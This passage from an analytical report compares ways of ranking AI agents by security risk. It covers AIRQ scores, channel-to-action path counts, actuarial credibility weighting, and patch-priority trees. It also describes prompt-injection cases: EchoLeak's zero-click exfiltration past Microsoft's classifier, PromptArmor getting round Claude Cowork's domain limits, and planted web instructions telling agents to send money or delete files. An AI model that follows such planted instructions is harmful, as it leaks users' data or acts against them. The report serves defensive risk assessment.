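where E is exposure, F is how feasible an attack is, I is impact, D is the maturity of the defences and O is how well the organisation could reconstruct an incident. They don't specify the function f, so two assessors with the same inputs could produce different rankings. The formula is best used as a checklist. They also assign typical priorities to seven kinds of deployment. Five are "high", including coding assistants, assistants that search private documents, and agents that handle email. A public chatbot without tools is "medium".

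The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) is the most detailed attempt to score whole agents. Its lead authors come from Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security services and would gain if buyers worried more about agents. The project calls itself independent and vendor-neutral, and its contributors include people from NIST, OWASP and other security companies. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes the method, which gives each agent three scores.

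The first is attack surface, from 1 to 10, with ten weighted factors:

| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Running tools | 15% |
| Data from outside | 14% |
| User input | 12% |
| Memory | 10% |
| Control of multi-step workflows | 10% |
| Reasoning | 8% |
| Planning | 8% |
| Communication with other agents | 8% |
| Configuration files and add-ons | 8% |
| Handling of output | 7% |

Each factor gets 0 to 4 points for the agent's design, plus up to 2 for published evidence of attacks on that agent, capped at 5. The second score is blast radius, the damage a compromised agent could do. It also runs from 1 to 10 and combines six factors: code execution and network access (20% each), and file access, credential access, autonomous actions and access to live infrastructure (15% each). The third score, defence, runs from 0 to 15 and gives up to 3 points each for input filters, isolation, limits on actions,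 output filters and monitoring. An approval system that users can switch off in one step gets at most 1 point.

The evidence points bring incident data into an exposure score, but they can only raise it. Suppose two agents meet the trifecta and score 2 on every design factor. Their attack surface would be 4.0, but the method sets a minimum of 4.8 for any agent with the trifecta. If researchers then publish serious flaws in one agent's tools and its handling of outside data, that agent rises to 5.16 and the other stays at 4.8. The first may be more dangerous, or it may only have been studied more. Neelou and colleagues recognise this problem and advise buyers to read a clean record as "unexamined, not safe".

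A composite score combines the three:

AIRQ score = B × (A × D / 7 + 5) / (A + 5)

A is attack surface, B is blast radius and D is defence. A higher score is supposed to be better, because it expresses how much risk an organisation can take on with the agent. But by design, a larger blast radius always raises the score, which favours powerful agents. An agent with A = 8, B = 8 and D = 3 scores 5.19, which Adversa AI labels low risk, although A and B are in the critical range and D is in the high-risk range. An agent with A = 5, B = 2 and D = 14 can do far less damage and is much better defended, yet it scores 3.0, which counts as high risk. A security team deciding which agent to fix first should use the three separate scores instead of the composite.

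An automated process scores the agents by having AI systems read public documents about each agent's default settings. People review the results it flags and approve the final list. Neelou and colleagues report that running tools explains 76% of the variation in blast radius. Part of that relationship is built into the blast radius score, because running code makes up a fifth of it and several other factors depend on tools. The 76% figure describes how the scores relate to each other and shows little about actual losses.

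### Counting the paths through an office assistant

A team that doesn't want to choose ten weights can count paths from channels to actions. Suppose an office assistant reads five untrusted text channels: email, web pages, shared documents, calendar invitations and tool results. It can take three harmful actions without approval: send email outside the company, pay an invoice and delete files. Text from any channel could trigger any action, so there are 5 × 3 = 15 paths.

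If the team stops the assistant from reading web pages, 4 × 3 = 12 paths remain. If the team instead requires approval for payments, 5 × 2 = 10 remain. Closing a channel removes one path for each harmful action, and controlling an action removes one path for each channel. Because this assistant has more channels than harmful actions, approvals look like the better choice.

The count gives every path the same weight, which hides large differences between paths. Suppose the team weights each channel by how easily an outsider can write to it: email 8, web pages 5, calendar invitations 4, tool results 2 and shared documents 1. It weights each action by the loss it could cause: outgoing email 10, payments 6 and deletion 1, because the company keeps backups. A path's weight is its channel's weight times its action's weight, so the total for all paths at the start is 20 × 17 = 340.

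| Change | Paths left | Weighted total left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop reading shared documents | 12 | 323 |
| Stop reading email | 12 | 204 |
| Require approval for deletion | 10 | 320 |
| Require approval for payments | 10 | 220 |
| Require approval for outgoing email | 10 | 140 |

Requiring approval for any one action lowers the unweighted total more than closing any one channel does. Closing email, however, lowers the weighted total more than requiring approval for payments or deletion does. Neither total accounts for lost usefulness, and an office assistant that can't read email may be useless.

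Attackers can also switch channels. If this assistant no longer reads web pages, someone who wants it to pay a false invoice can send it an email instead, so going from 15 paths to 12 may do nothing to stop them. Requiring approval for payments protects against the false invoice whichever channel it comes through. This supports David C's advice to put more effort into limiting actions than into keeping malicious text away from the model.

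The 15 paths also don't give an attacker 15 independent chances, because the same model processes all five channels. Wording that manipulates the model in an email may also work in a calendar invitation.

The count also assumes that reviewers refuse every harmful request. Willison describes a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its commands. When the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% of the developers refused it. If reviewers refuse a share r of harmful requests, the office assistant has the equivalent of 15 − 5r open paths, or 14.3 at 13.6%. Closing a channel leaves 12, so approval is better only if reviewers refuse more than 60% of harmful requests. An employee who sees two payment requests a week may well be more careful than a developer who sees dozens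 of commands an hour. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was promoting an automatic check that would have blocked 89% of the same commands. At that rate, about 10.6 paths would remain.

The team may also have missed a way for data to get out. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Those messages could contain images from outside websites, and opening a message made the user's computer request the images. Willison reports that an attacker could use those requests to collect links to the user's files. A team counting harmful actions would probably have left out sending messages to the user's own inbox, because it sounds harmless.

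### When almost every agent fails the test

Neelou and colleagues found the lethal trifecta in 98% of the agents they scored, including every agent in eight of their ten classes. The result is less surprising because, according to Adversa AI, each agent had to have at least two of four abilities: acting autonomously, using tools, keeping lasting memory and breaking a task into steps. The project left out systems that only chat. Even so, companies buy these kinds of agent, and checking for the trifecta can't rank them because nearly all of them have it.

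The 100 agents form 4,950 pairs. The trifecta separates two agents only if one has it and the other doesn't, which is true of 98 × 2 = 196 pairs, or 4%. A test that half the agents passed would separate about 50% of the pairs.

The minimum score of 4.8 causes the same problem on AIRQ's attack surface scale. Forty-nine of the 100 agents score below 5 on it, but all except two agents have the trifecta and so get at least 4.8. At least 47 agents, almost half, must therefore score between 4.8 and 5 on a scale that runs to 10. The ten weighted factors may have shown differences among some of these agents before the minimum raised them to the same score.

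The trifecta is still useful for designing an agent, because it shows a developer which connections to remove. To rank agents that all have it, a team needs to compare how exposed they are, and four questions are enough for most of that comparison.

An agent's exposure depends first on who can write to the channels it reads. An agent that reads email from anyone is easier to attack than one that reads only what employees write. Meta gives the example of an internal coding agent whose developers filter everything it reads by author. Neelou and colleagues found that agents that work with company data had the smallest attack surfaces, because the operator chooses most of their sources.

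Exposure also depends on what the agent can reach. Neelou and colleagues suggest sorting agents by whether they can only read, can also write, or can also execute code. The account an agent uses matters too. An agent that works under an employee's account can open everything that employee can, which is more than it could open with its own narrow account.

The team should also ask whether the harm can be undone. Neelou and colleagues contrast a voice agent that issues a refund within milliseconds with a coding agent whose changes a developer can reverse later. They estimate that 38% of the agents complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could respond. Reading data can also cause irreversible harm, because nobody can recall leaked data. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before it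 sends a reply doesn't undo its reading of a sensitive record, and the information could still leak through another permitted route.

Finally, the team should find out whether something other than the model enforces the limits on where data can go. An instruction never to email customer records is only more text, and a planted instruction may override it. A separate program can record where each piece of data came from and block any message that would carry private data to an unapproved address, even when the model follows a planted instruction. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend that such a system also keep track of who authorised each action and which untrusted text influenced it.

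These questions can distinguish between agents that fall in the same category under the trifecta. The three invented agents below can all access private data, read untrusted content and communicate outside the company.

| | Customer support agent | Sales analysis agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to it | Any customer | Suppliers with an account | Anyone who publishes a software package |
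| What it can reach | One customer's record at a time | All sales records | Source code, sales records and cloud passwords |
| Whether harm can be undone | Mostly, since refunds stop at $50 | No, if records leak | No, if records or passwords leak |
| Limits outside the model | Payment software enforces the $50 cap | Mail software allows only ten approved recipients | None |

The coding agent is at least as exposed as the others in every row, so it should come first whatever weights the team uses. The order of the other two depends on judgement, because more people can write to the support agent but the sales agent can reach far more data.

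The last row also affects how to read the rows above it. Because the sales agent can write to only ten recipients, a planted instruction can't make it send its records to a stranger, though it could make it send one client's figures to another. OpenAI similarly distinguishes an agent's "reachable surface", everything it can access or do, from its "effective blast radius", the harm still possible with controls in force. The second is closer to residual risk.

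A limit lowers the blast radius only if it works. By default, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could send data only to approved internet domains. Willison describes how the security company PromptArmor bypassed this limit in January 2026. Anthropic's own domain was approved, so the researchers planted instructions that made the agent upload the user's files to an attacker-controlled Anthropic account. Before a team moves an agent down the ranking because of a limit, someone should therefore try to bypass that limit.

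## The case for combining exposure with incident data

A team that has mapped an agent's channels and tools knows how attacks could happen, but not how many to expect in a year. Its incident log counts only the attacks that someone noticed, and for a new agent that count is usually zero. To combine the two, the team estimates risk from exposure and then adjusts the estimate using the incident log. It must decide how much weight to give the log, a problem insurers have studied for decades.

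### How insurers combine two estimates

An insurer can price a risk by experience rating, which uses the risk's own past losses, or by exposure rating, which uses its size and features. A delivery company with 500 vans and ten years of claims has enough of a record for experience rating. If a company bought its first van last week, its record is too short, so its insurer looks at the type of van, the area and the driver.

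IRMI's insurance glossary entry *exposure rating* associates the method mainly with excess-of-loss reinsurance, in which one insurer covers the part of another's losses above an agreed amount. Few losses are that large, so several years without one reveal little about the risk. Mashitz, a reinsurance actuary, wrote that pricing this cover ideally involves both exposure rating and experience rating, which is based on past losses. Clark's *Credibility for a Tower of Excess Layers* describes a weighted average as the traditional way to combine them.

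Credibility theory supplies the weights. Mahler and Dean, in *Credibility*, describe it as a set of tools for dealing with randomness in the data that people use to predict future events or costs. OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives the formula that Hans Bühlmann published in 1967:

estimate = Z × observed loss rate + (1 − Z) × starting estimate

Z = n / (n + k)

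Z is the credibility weight, the share of the estimate that rests on observed losses. n is the amount of experience, measured for example in vehicle-years. When n equals k, the observed losses and the starting estimate count equally. As n grows, Z approaches 1 but never reaches it.

Actuaries calculate k from two variances:

k = average variance of one policyholder's losses / variance between policyholders' true loss rates

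If losses vary from year to year mostly by luck, k is large and the insurer needs a long record before trusting it. Real differences between policyholders make k small, so a policyholder's own record counts for more, because the group's average is a poor guide to any one of them.

One of the chapter's exercises concerns a company with 13 claims in 36 vehicle-years, or 0.36 per vehicle a year, compared with an average of 0.5 for its group. Under the exercise's assumptions k is 10, so Z is 36/46 = 0.78 and the estimated rate is 0.39. The company will run 18 vehicles next year, so the insurer should expect about seven claims.

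An older method gives the record all the weight once it contains enough claims. An insurer needs about 1,537 claims for the observed number to have a 95% chance of being within 5% of the expected number. With fewer, the weight is the square root of the ratio of recorded claims to 1,537, so ten recorded attacks of one kind would get a weight of 0.08. A record with no claims would get no weight, even if it covered a thousand years of operation. Bühlmann's formula avoids this because n measures how much activity the insurer has observed, not how many losses.

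### What an empty record proves

A long record with no successful attacks is evidence that the attack rate is low, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on that rate. If successful attacks happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of seeing none in a period when λ are expected is then e^−λ, which falls to 5% when λ is about 3. So after n agent-years (one agent-year is one agent operating for one year) without a successful attack, the upper 95% bound is about 3/n successful attacks per agent-year. Any higher rate would have produced at least one more than 95% of the time.

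Ten agent-years without an incident give an upper bound of 0.3 incidents per agent-year. The true rate could be close to that or close to zero, because the rule sets only an upper limit. The rule also works for tests. In the Anthropic test that Willison reported, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded, which puts the bound at 3/720, or about 0.4% per attempt. If the true rate were that high, an attacker who made 1,000 similar attempts would succeed about four times.

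The bound is too low if the agents tend to fail together. Ten agents on the same model and behind the same filters may all resist the usual attacks but fail against the same new one, so watching them for a year reveals less than ten independent agent-years would. The bound is also too low if some attacks succeed unnoticed. If the team detects one success in ten, ten agent-years of logs are only as informative as one agent-year of perfect monitoring, and the bound rises from 0.3 to 3.

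### Updating an exposure estimate

The rule of three uses only the incident record. In a hypothetical example that adds exposure, each of a company's agents reads 50,000 emails a year. The security team guesses that 0.08% of the emails contain planted instructions and that an agent follows 1% of those, which gives 40 attempts and 0.4 successful attacks per agent-year. Because the team counted the emails but guessed both percentages, it gives the estimate only as much weight as five agent-years of observation with two successful attacks.

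A gamma distribution can represent this belief. It is a curve that shows how probable each possible attack rate is, and the team's curve has a shape of 2 and a rate of 5, which gives a mean of 2/5 = 0.4. It puts 90% of the probability between 0.07 and 0.95 attacks per agent-year, so the team is allowing for a large error. OpenActTexts shows that updating a gamma distribution with Poisson counts gives exactly the same answer as Bühlmann's formula, with k equal to the gamma's rate:

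new estimate = (2 + successful attacks recorded) / (5 + agent-years observed)

Ten agent-years then pass with no recorded incident. If the team detects every successful exploit, the estimate falls to 2/15 = 0.13. If it detects one in ten, the ten agent-years count as one, and the estimate falls only to 2/6 = 0.33.

| Share of successes detected | Credibility weight | New estimate | Upper 95% bound from the record alone |
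|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| One in ten | 0.17 | 0.33 | 3 |
| One in a hundred | 0.02 | 0.39 | 30 |

With one-in-ten detection, the log would be empty about two times in three even if the original estimate of 0.4 were right. With perfect detection, it would be empty only 2% of the time, so an empty log would give the team good reason to lower its estimate.

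The detection rate can determine whether a recorded incident raises or lowers the estimate. Suppose the log contained one successful attack. If the team detected every success, the estimate would fall to 3/15 = 0.20, because the team would have expected to record four. If it detected one in ten, the estimate would rise to 3/6 = 0.50, because the team would have expected to record only 0.4. In this example, one recorded attack raises the estimate whenever the team detects fewer than a quarter of successes.

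Bühlmann's formula assumes that a policyholder's exposure stays the same from year to year. If an agent gains a payment tool in March, a January without incidents is weak evidence of its risk in April. The team should revise the starting estimate instead of waiting for incidents.

Short records can contain useful evidence besides major losses. Clark improves the traditional average for reinsurance by adding evidence from lower layers, where losses are smaller and more frequent. A security team could similarly count how often an agent followed a planted instruction but a permission check blocked the action. These near misses would show how often attacks get past the model, though not how much a completed attack would cost.

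### Decision trees that use both kinds of evidence

Teams that patch ordinary software can combine the two kinds of evidence without calculating a weight. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) proposed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) to avoid some of the problems with CVSS. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and the answers lead to an action instead of a score.

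CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, from Carnegie Mellon University's centre for coordinating work on software flaws, sets out the tree for organisations that install patches. It has four questions:

- whether anyone has exploited the flaw (no evidence, a public demonstration, or active exploitation);
- how exposed the affected system is (small, controlled or open);
- whether attackers can automate the exploit;
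- how badly an exploit would affect people's safety and the organisation's mission (four levels).

Each of the 72 combinations of answers leads to one of four priorities: defer the patch, install it during scheduled maintenance, install it sooner than usual ("out of cycle"), or install it immediately. The table covers flaws that attackers can exploit automatically and whose impact would be very high.

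| | Small exposure | Controlled exposure | Open exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence of exploitation | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out of cycle |
| Public demonstration | Scheduled | Out of cycle | Out of cycle |
| Active exploitation | Out of cycle | Out of cycle | Immediate |

An unexploited flaw on an open system gets the same priority here as an actively exploited flaw on a system that few people can reach.

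Exploitation affects the priority more than exposure does across all 72 combinations. Changing exposure from small to open, with the other answers fixed, raises the priority in 12 of 24 cases and never by more than one level. Changing exploitation from none to active raises it in 23 of 24 cases, twice by two levels. An immediate patch requires both active exploitation and open exposure. These counts treat all combinations equally, although some are much more common than others in a typical workload.

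An analyst could answer the same questions about a company's own payment agent, even though it has no CVE identifier. Strangers can email the agent, attackers can automate those emails, and CERT/CC treats a well-known method of exploitation like a public demonstration. So the agent would get at least scheduled work, and out-of-cycle work if the impact were high, before anyone had recorded an attack on it.

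CISA's own SSVC guide (2022) has no separate question about exposure, although its question about automation accounts for how exposed affected systems usually are. CISA warns in the guide that exploitation status does not predict future exploitation. The guide also has no "unknown" answer, so analysts choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. An analyst who answers "none" for an unmonitored flaw gives it the same status as a closely monitored flaw with a clean record, even though the two records would get very different weights under credibility theory.

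CISA's June 2026 directive uses four factors to set deadlines for fixing software flaws: public exposure, known exploitation, automation and technical impact. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells tools for managing such flaws, each factor is a yes-or-no question, and the deadlines run from three days to the next system upgrade. CISA publishes the answers on the last three factors for every CVE, but each agency has to work out which of its systems are publicly exposed.

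Tenable reports that an agency has three days to fix a flaw in a publicly exposed system when attackers can automate the exploit and gain total control, even if the flaw isn't in KEV. A flaw with no recorded exploit can therefore get the shortest deadline partly because the system is exposed, whereas the Carnegie Mellon tree reserves its top priority for flaws under active attack. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that an agency can get a longer deadline by taking a system off the internet.

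CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of flaws needed fixing within three days and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. The rule narrows the urgent work, but these figures don't show whether it selects the right flaws.

FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for certifying cloud services, goes further by requiring a cloud provider, from 7 December 2026, to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless it has evidence that they can't. This is a cautious starting estimate that evidence can change.

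Critics doubt the quality of the inputs. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says that information about automation and technical impact may be incomplete or hard to verify, and that the guidance doesn't address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* that Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs questions who will make sure that agencies assess risk instead of just completing a checklist. Calderone advises defenders to build their own combination of KEV, EPSS and local context.

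### Survey places in OWASP's web list

OWASP takes another approach in its older list for web applications, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (latest edition 2025). OWASP chose eight of the ten categories using contributors' test results for more than 2.8 million applications, and the other two using a survey of practitioners.

OWASP reserves the two places because test data lag behind new kinds of weakness. Researchers first have to discover a new kind of weakness and work out how to test for it, and toolmakers then have to automate the test. It may take years before anyone can run the test on a large scale, and some weaknesses may never be testable in this way.

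Software supply chain failures, such as a tampered component, ranked third on OWASP's list even though they had the fewest occurrences in the data. Survey respondents voted overwhelmingly for them as a top concern, and OWASP attributes the low count to the difficulty of testing for them. The known flaws in this category also had the highest average scores for ease of exploitation and impact. Practitioners also voted logging and alerting failures onto the list, in ninth place. OWASP expects test data to always understate these failures, which also leave other attacks unrecorded.

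The OWASP list is only a partial precedent for combining exposure with incidents, because its test results record weaknesses, not attacks. OWASP calculates the share of applications with at least one instance of each weakness. It ignores repeated instances within an application because automated tools list every one, while human testers tend to list a weakness once. A common weakness that nobody exploits could therefore rank high. OWASP's handling of incomplete data is a more useful precedent, since it limits how much the data affect the ranking and states openly where it used the survey results instead.

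### Fixed weights and growing weights

For its 2026 LLM list, OWASP gave incident data a quarter of the weight for every risk. Credibility theory would set the weight separately for each risk, according to how much activity the record covers and how many successes it catches. If d is the share of successes detected, then

Z = dn / (dn + k)

A weight of 0.25 is correct only when dn is a third of k. For the company with a k of five agent-years, that means about 1.7 agent-years of perfect monitoring. After ten agent-years, 0.25 would be correct only if the team detected one in six successful exploits, and the correct weight rises with the detection rate.

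A fixed weight also leaves part of the starting estimate's error in place, however much data accumulates. Suppose the true rate is 0.05 attacks per agent-year and the starting estimate is 0.4. Even with perfect records, a fixed weight of one quarter on the incident data gives 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.31, about six times too high. With a growing weight and one-in-ten detection, 1,000 agent-years would produce five recorded attacks on average and an estimate of 7/105, or about 0.07.

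Growing weights would probably affect OWASP's two most disputed risks differently. Misinformation often has visible victims, so its incident record should get a fairly large weight. If poor recording explains the low count for prompt injection, as Lambros argues, that record should get a small weight, and prompt injection should stay near its place in the vote. If strong defences explain the low count, as OWASP argues, the record should get more weight.

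Fixed weights have the advantage that everyone can see them in advance and nobody has to estimate a detection rate. With a growing weight, someone who dislikes the result can argue for a different k or d. A team can reduce this problem by choosing k, and deciding how to measure d, before it looks at the incident counts.

### What the starting estimate and the final score can hide

Insurers usually have a better starting point than security teams. They calculate the average for a policyholder's group from other policyholders' losses, and the differences between those policyholders help them calculate k. A company with new agents may have neither a group average nor the data to calculate k. OpenActTexts notes that actuaries also sometimes choose k by judgement. They pick a small value if they want the estimate to respond quickly to losses and a large one if they want it to be stable.

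That choice can matter as much as the detection rate. If the team had given its estimate of 0.4 the weight of 50 agent-years instead of five, ten perfectly monitored agent-years without an attack would lower it only to 20/60 = 0.33. With the weight of five, the team got the same result when it could detect only one in ten successful attacks.

Until someone records an incident, the starting estimate also decides the ranking of agents with the same k, period of observation and detection rate. Suppose one such agent starts at 0.4 and another at 0.04. An empty record lowers both estimates by the same factor, so the first remains ten times the second and the combined ranking matches the exposure ranking. An empty record can change the order only if the agents differ in how long or how well the team has watched them, or in how firmly it held its starting estimates.

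An unknown detection rate can also make the team's warning hard to refute. Suppose the team thinks it is equally likely that its monitors catch every successful attack or only one in ten. Given its starting estimate, ten agent-years without a detected incident are 6.25 times as likely with poor detection as with perfect detection. The team should therefore become 86% sure that its detection is poor, and its attack estimate falls only to 0.31. This is reasonable if the starting estimate was sound. But a team that had greatly overestimated the risk would follow the same steps and blame its monitoring, so its warning would be nearly as hard to refute as the claims that Herley criticised. To avoid this, the team needs evidence about detection from outside the incident count, which it could get by planting harmless instructions and seeing how many its monitors report.

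Combining the estimates can also hide a discrepancy that someone should investigate. Suppose that agent A starts at 0.4 and has no attacks in ten perfectly monitored agent-years, while agent B starts at 0.13 and its record shows the same rate. Both combined estimates are 0.13. Agent B's exposure estimate matches its record, but agent A's differs so much from its record that the team should find out whether its defences are working, attackers aren't interested or the exposure estimate was wrong. The risk register should therefore show the starting estimate, the recorded attacks and the credibility weight beside the combined figure.

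## Do few recorded exploits mean few attacks?

Practitioners have ranked prompt injection first in OWASP's list for three years running, as Infosecurity Magazine noted, but it ranked twelfth in the incident record. How reassuring that lower rank is depends on how many successful attacks end up in a database. In the invented example below, Flaw A is a bug in ordinary software and Injection B is a prompt injection attack on agents.

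| | Flaw A | Injection B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that succeed | 10% | 10% |
| Successful attacks | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share detected | 80% | 8% |
| Detected attacks | 80 | 80 |
| Share of detected attacks recorded | 50% | 5% |
| Records | 40 | 4 |

B succeeds ten times as often as A but has a tenth as many records. There is one record for every 2.5 successful attacks with A, and one for every 250 with B.

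Better reporting alone would not correct the ranking. If B's victims reported half of the attacks they detected, as A's do, B would also have 40 records and the two would tie. Detection would have to improve too. If B's victims instead improved only their monitoring, detecting 80% of attacks but still reporting 5% of those, B's count would rise from 4 to 40 even though attackers had done nothing new.

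### Where an attack drops out of the record

Suppose a company's AI agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's email and sends the customer list to an outside address. Someone has to notice the attack before it can appear in a public database, but nothing looks like a break-in because the agent used its own account and its ordinary permission to send email.

The model itself might warn of an attack, and the 5,200 test runs by Khodayari and colleagues give a rough idea of how often that happens. Models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs and warned about it in only six of those, so 93% of the successful attacks came with no warning. Some of the 81 would still have been obvious to a reader, because many planted instructions ask for random numbers or similar nonsense, but an instruction to copy a file quietly would leave no such trace.

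Models flagged an injection in 838 runs, and the attack failed in all but six of them. A company that used its models' warnings to count attacks would therefore miss some of the failed attacks and nearly all the successful ones.

Next, someone has to work out the cause. An investigator who learns that the customer list has leaked needs the text the agent was reading at the time, and that text may be gone. Khodayari and colleagues took their web pages from an October 2025 crawl. In January 2026 they reloaded pages that had contained instructions in their HTML elements, and about a third of those instructions had disappeared, for example because a job listing had closed or a form had changed. Unless the agent's operator keeps a copy of everything the agent reads, the investigator may attribute the leak to a careless employee or a stolen password.

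The company then has to tell someone outside. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between vulnerability disclosure and AI security, points out that the EU's AI Act requires reports of AI incidents to describe their harm and impact, but not their security-related origins. Most other schemes for reporting AI incidents don't focus on security either. A report on the leaked customer list could meet such a scheme's requirements without mentioning the email.

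Finally, an attack can be recorded only if it falls within the database's scope, and the CVE catalogue doesn't cover flaws in how one company connected a model to its inbox. It does cover many other AI vulnerabilities. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 2,130 AI-related CVEs published in 2025, 34.6% more than the year before, while the whole catalogue grew by 17.9%.

### EchoLeak, a record without a known attack

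Every step of the attack worked in EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email could make Copilot leak any data it could access, without the user clicking on anything. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, groups it with attacks that send private data out in a web address, like the one on Salesforce's agent. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions and bypassed a measure that removed links.

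Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Customers had nothing to install because Microsoft fixed the service on its own side, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

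The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, known as EchoLeak, maliciously. A count based on CVE entries still includes EchoLeak, but it misses an unnoticed theft from a home-built agent. Such counts can therefore be too high or too low, which makes them hard to correct by multiplying them all by the same factor.

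Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers had not reached sensitive user data. Microsoft may have missed some attacks, though it runs the service and so was in a better position to check than most companies with agents would be. The flaw stayed open for about four months after Aim Labs reported it, and for an unknown time before that. The email was also written to get past Microsoft's classifier, so a search for earlier attacks would have needed a better way to recognise them.

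### One CVE among eight incidents

OWASP's volunteers also collect AI incidents by hand, in a quarterly round-up that doesn't depend on CVE numbers. The year's first round-up (OWASP, 2026) covers 1 January to 11 April, and one of its eight incidents had a CVE. That isn't enough to conclude that the catalogue misses seven attacks in eight.

The evidence is too limited to support that conclusion. Even if the eight incidents were a random sample of AI incidents, which they aren't, the true share with a CVE could be anywhere from under 1% to 53%. OWASP describes the round-up as not exhaustive, and its edition for the following quarter consists of six selected cases. For a 2025 edition, OWASP (2025) used online sources and submitted reports, and included both attacks and researchers' discoveries.

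Some of the incidents would not have had a CVE under any reasonable system. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes one of the largest, a breach of Mexican government agencies that exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. The attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to speed up their own work, so the breach does not count as a case of a fooled agent, recorded or unrecorded. In another case, researchers showed that an agent on Google's Vertex AI platform could misuse its default permissions to extract credentials. A third was a breach of the data company Mercor, which investigators linked to tampered versions of LiteLLM.

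The round-up does support Rock Lambros's explanation for the low count, that the databases were built for something else. SC Media reports that many of the risks came from misconfiguration, excessive permissions and faulty design more than from ordinary software bugs.

Other databases catch some of what the CVE catalogue leaves out. GrafanaGhost was a flaw in the AI features of Grafana, a program for displaying a company's data, that allowed an attacker to extract financial and customer records by indirect prompt injection. It had no CVE number, but the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards lists it in *GrafanaGhost AI Vulnerability Enables Silent Data Exfiltration* (2026). That monitor was not among the four sources behind OWASP's 2026 ranking. But GrafanaGhost, too, was found by researchers, so including the monitor would add to the count of known flaws but not necessarily to the count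 of attacks.

### Searching for attacks directly

Researchers can avoid the reporting chain by looking for planted instructions where attackers leave them. The public web is the easiest place to search, because anyone can download much of it.

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages each. Most of the text that looked like prompt injection turned out to be articles about prompt injection. Google's researchers therefore searched for typical phrases, had the company's Gemini model judge whether each one belonged to the page's normal content, and then checked the results by hand.

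The remaining injections were mostly pranks, website owners' guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to make assistants promote a business or to keep AI systems away. One site was set up to lure AI readers to a page that never stops loading. A few injections were written to steal data, and some to delete all the files on the reader's computer. The researchers found few signs of skill. Security researchers had published working methods for data theft in 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them.

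Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so it is hard to judge whether the rise was due to chance. If the first scan had found 25 malicious pages, a 32% rise would mean eight more, which could easily be chance, but the same percentage rise from 2,500 pages would be unlikely to be.

Khodayari and colleagues examined the 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, as well as pages from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected computers. They confirmed 15,387 injections in all, most of them placed by the sites' own operators. They sorted the injections by purpose, and one injection could have several.

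| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Nine of the 13 theft attempts only asked the model to reveal its standing instructions, and the other four sought secrets. Another 157 injections, part of the first group, contained commands, such as one to delete a database table. Judging by these counts, the web is far from full of traps for agents.

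The low compliance rates for structured pages overstate the models' resistance, since some attacks failed only because the model produced nothing usable. The longest formats, a page's HTML and the raw server response, overloaded some of the models, and a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw runs ended in errors. A structured snapshot of the page as a browser shows it is the fairer comparison, because it caused errors in 3.5% of runs. Compliance with that format was still only 1.1%, against 3.9% for plain text, so preserving a page's structure probably does reduce compliance.

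A more alarming account came in March 2026 from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks. Unit 42 used data sent back by the company's security products and describes 12 cases in detail. Two websites contained instructions for visiting AI agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Another page advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 believes this is the first reported attempt of its kind, and it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against an ad reviewer in use.

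In Unit 42's data, 28.6% of injections were instructions to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% were instructions to destroy data. In Khodayari and colleagues' results, by contrast, commands of every kind together made up about 1%. Different samples may explain the gap, but this can't be checked because Unit 42 reports percentages without the total number of injections or pages.

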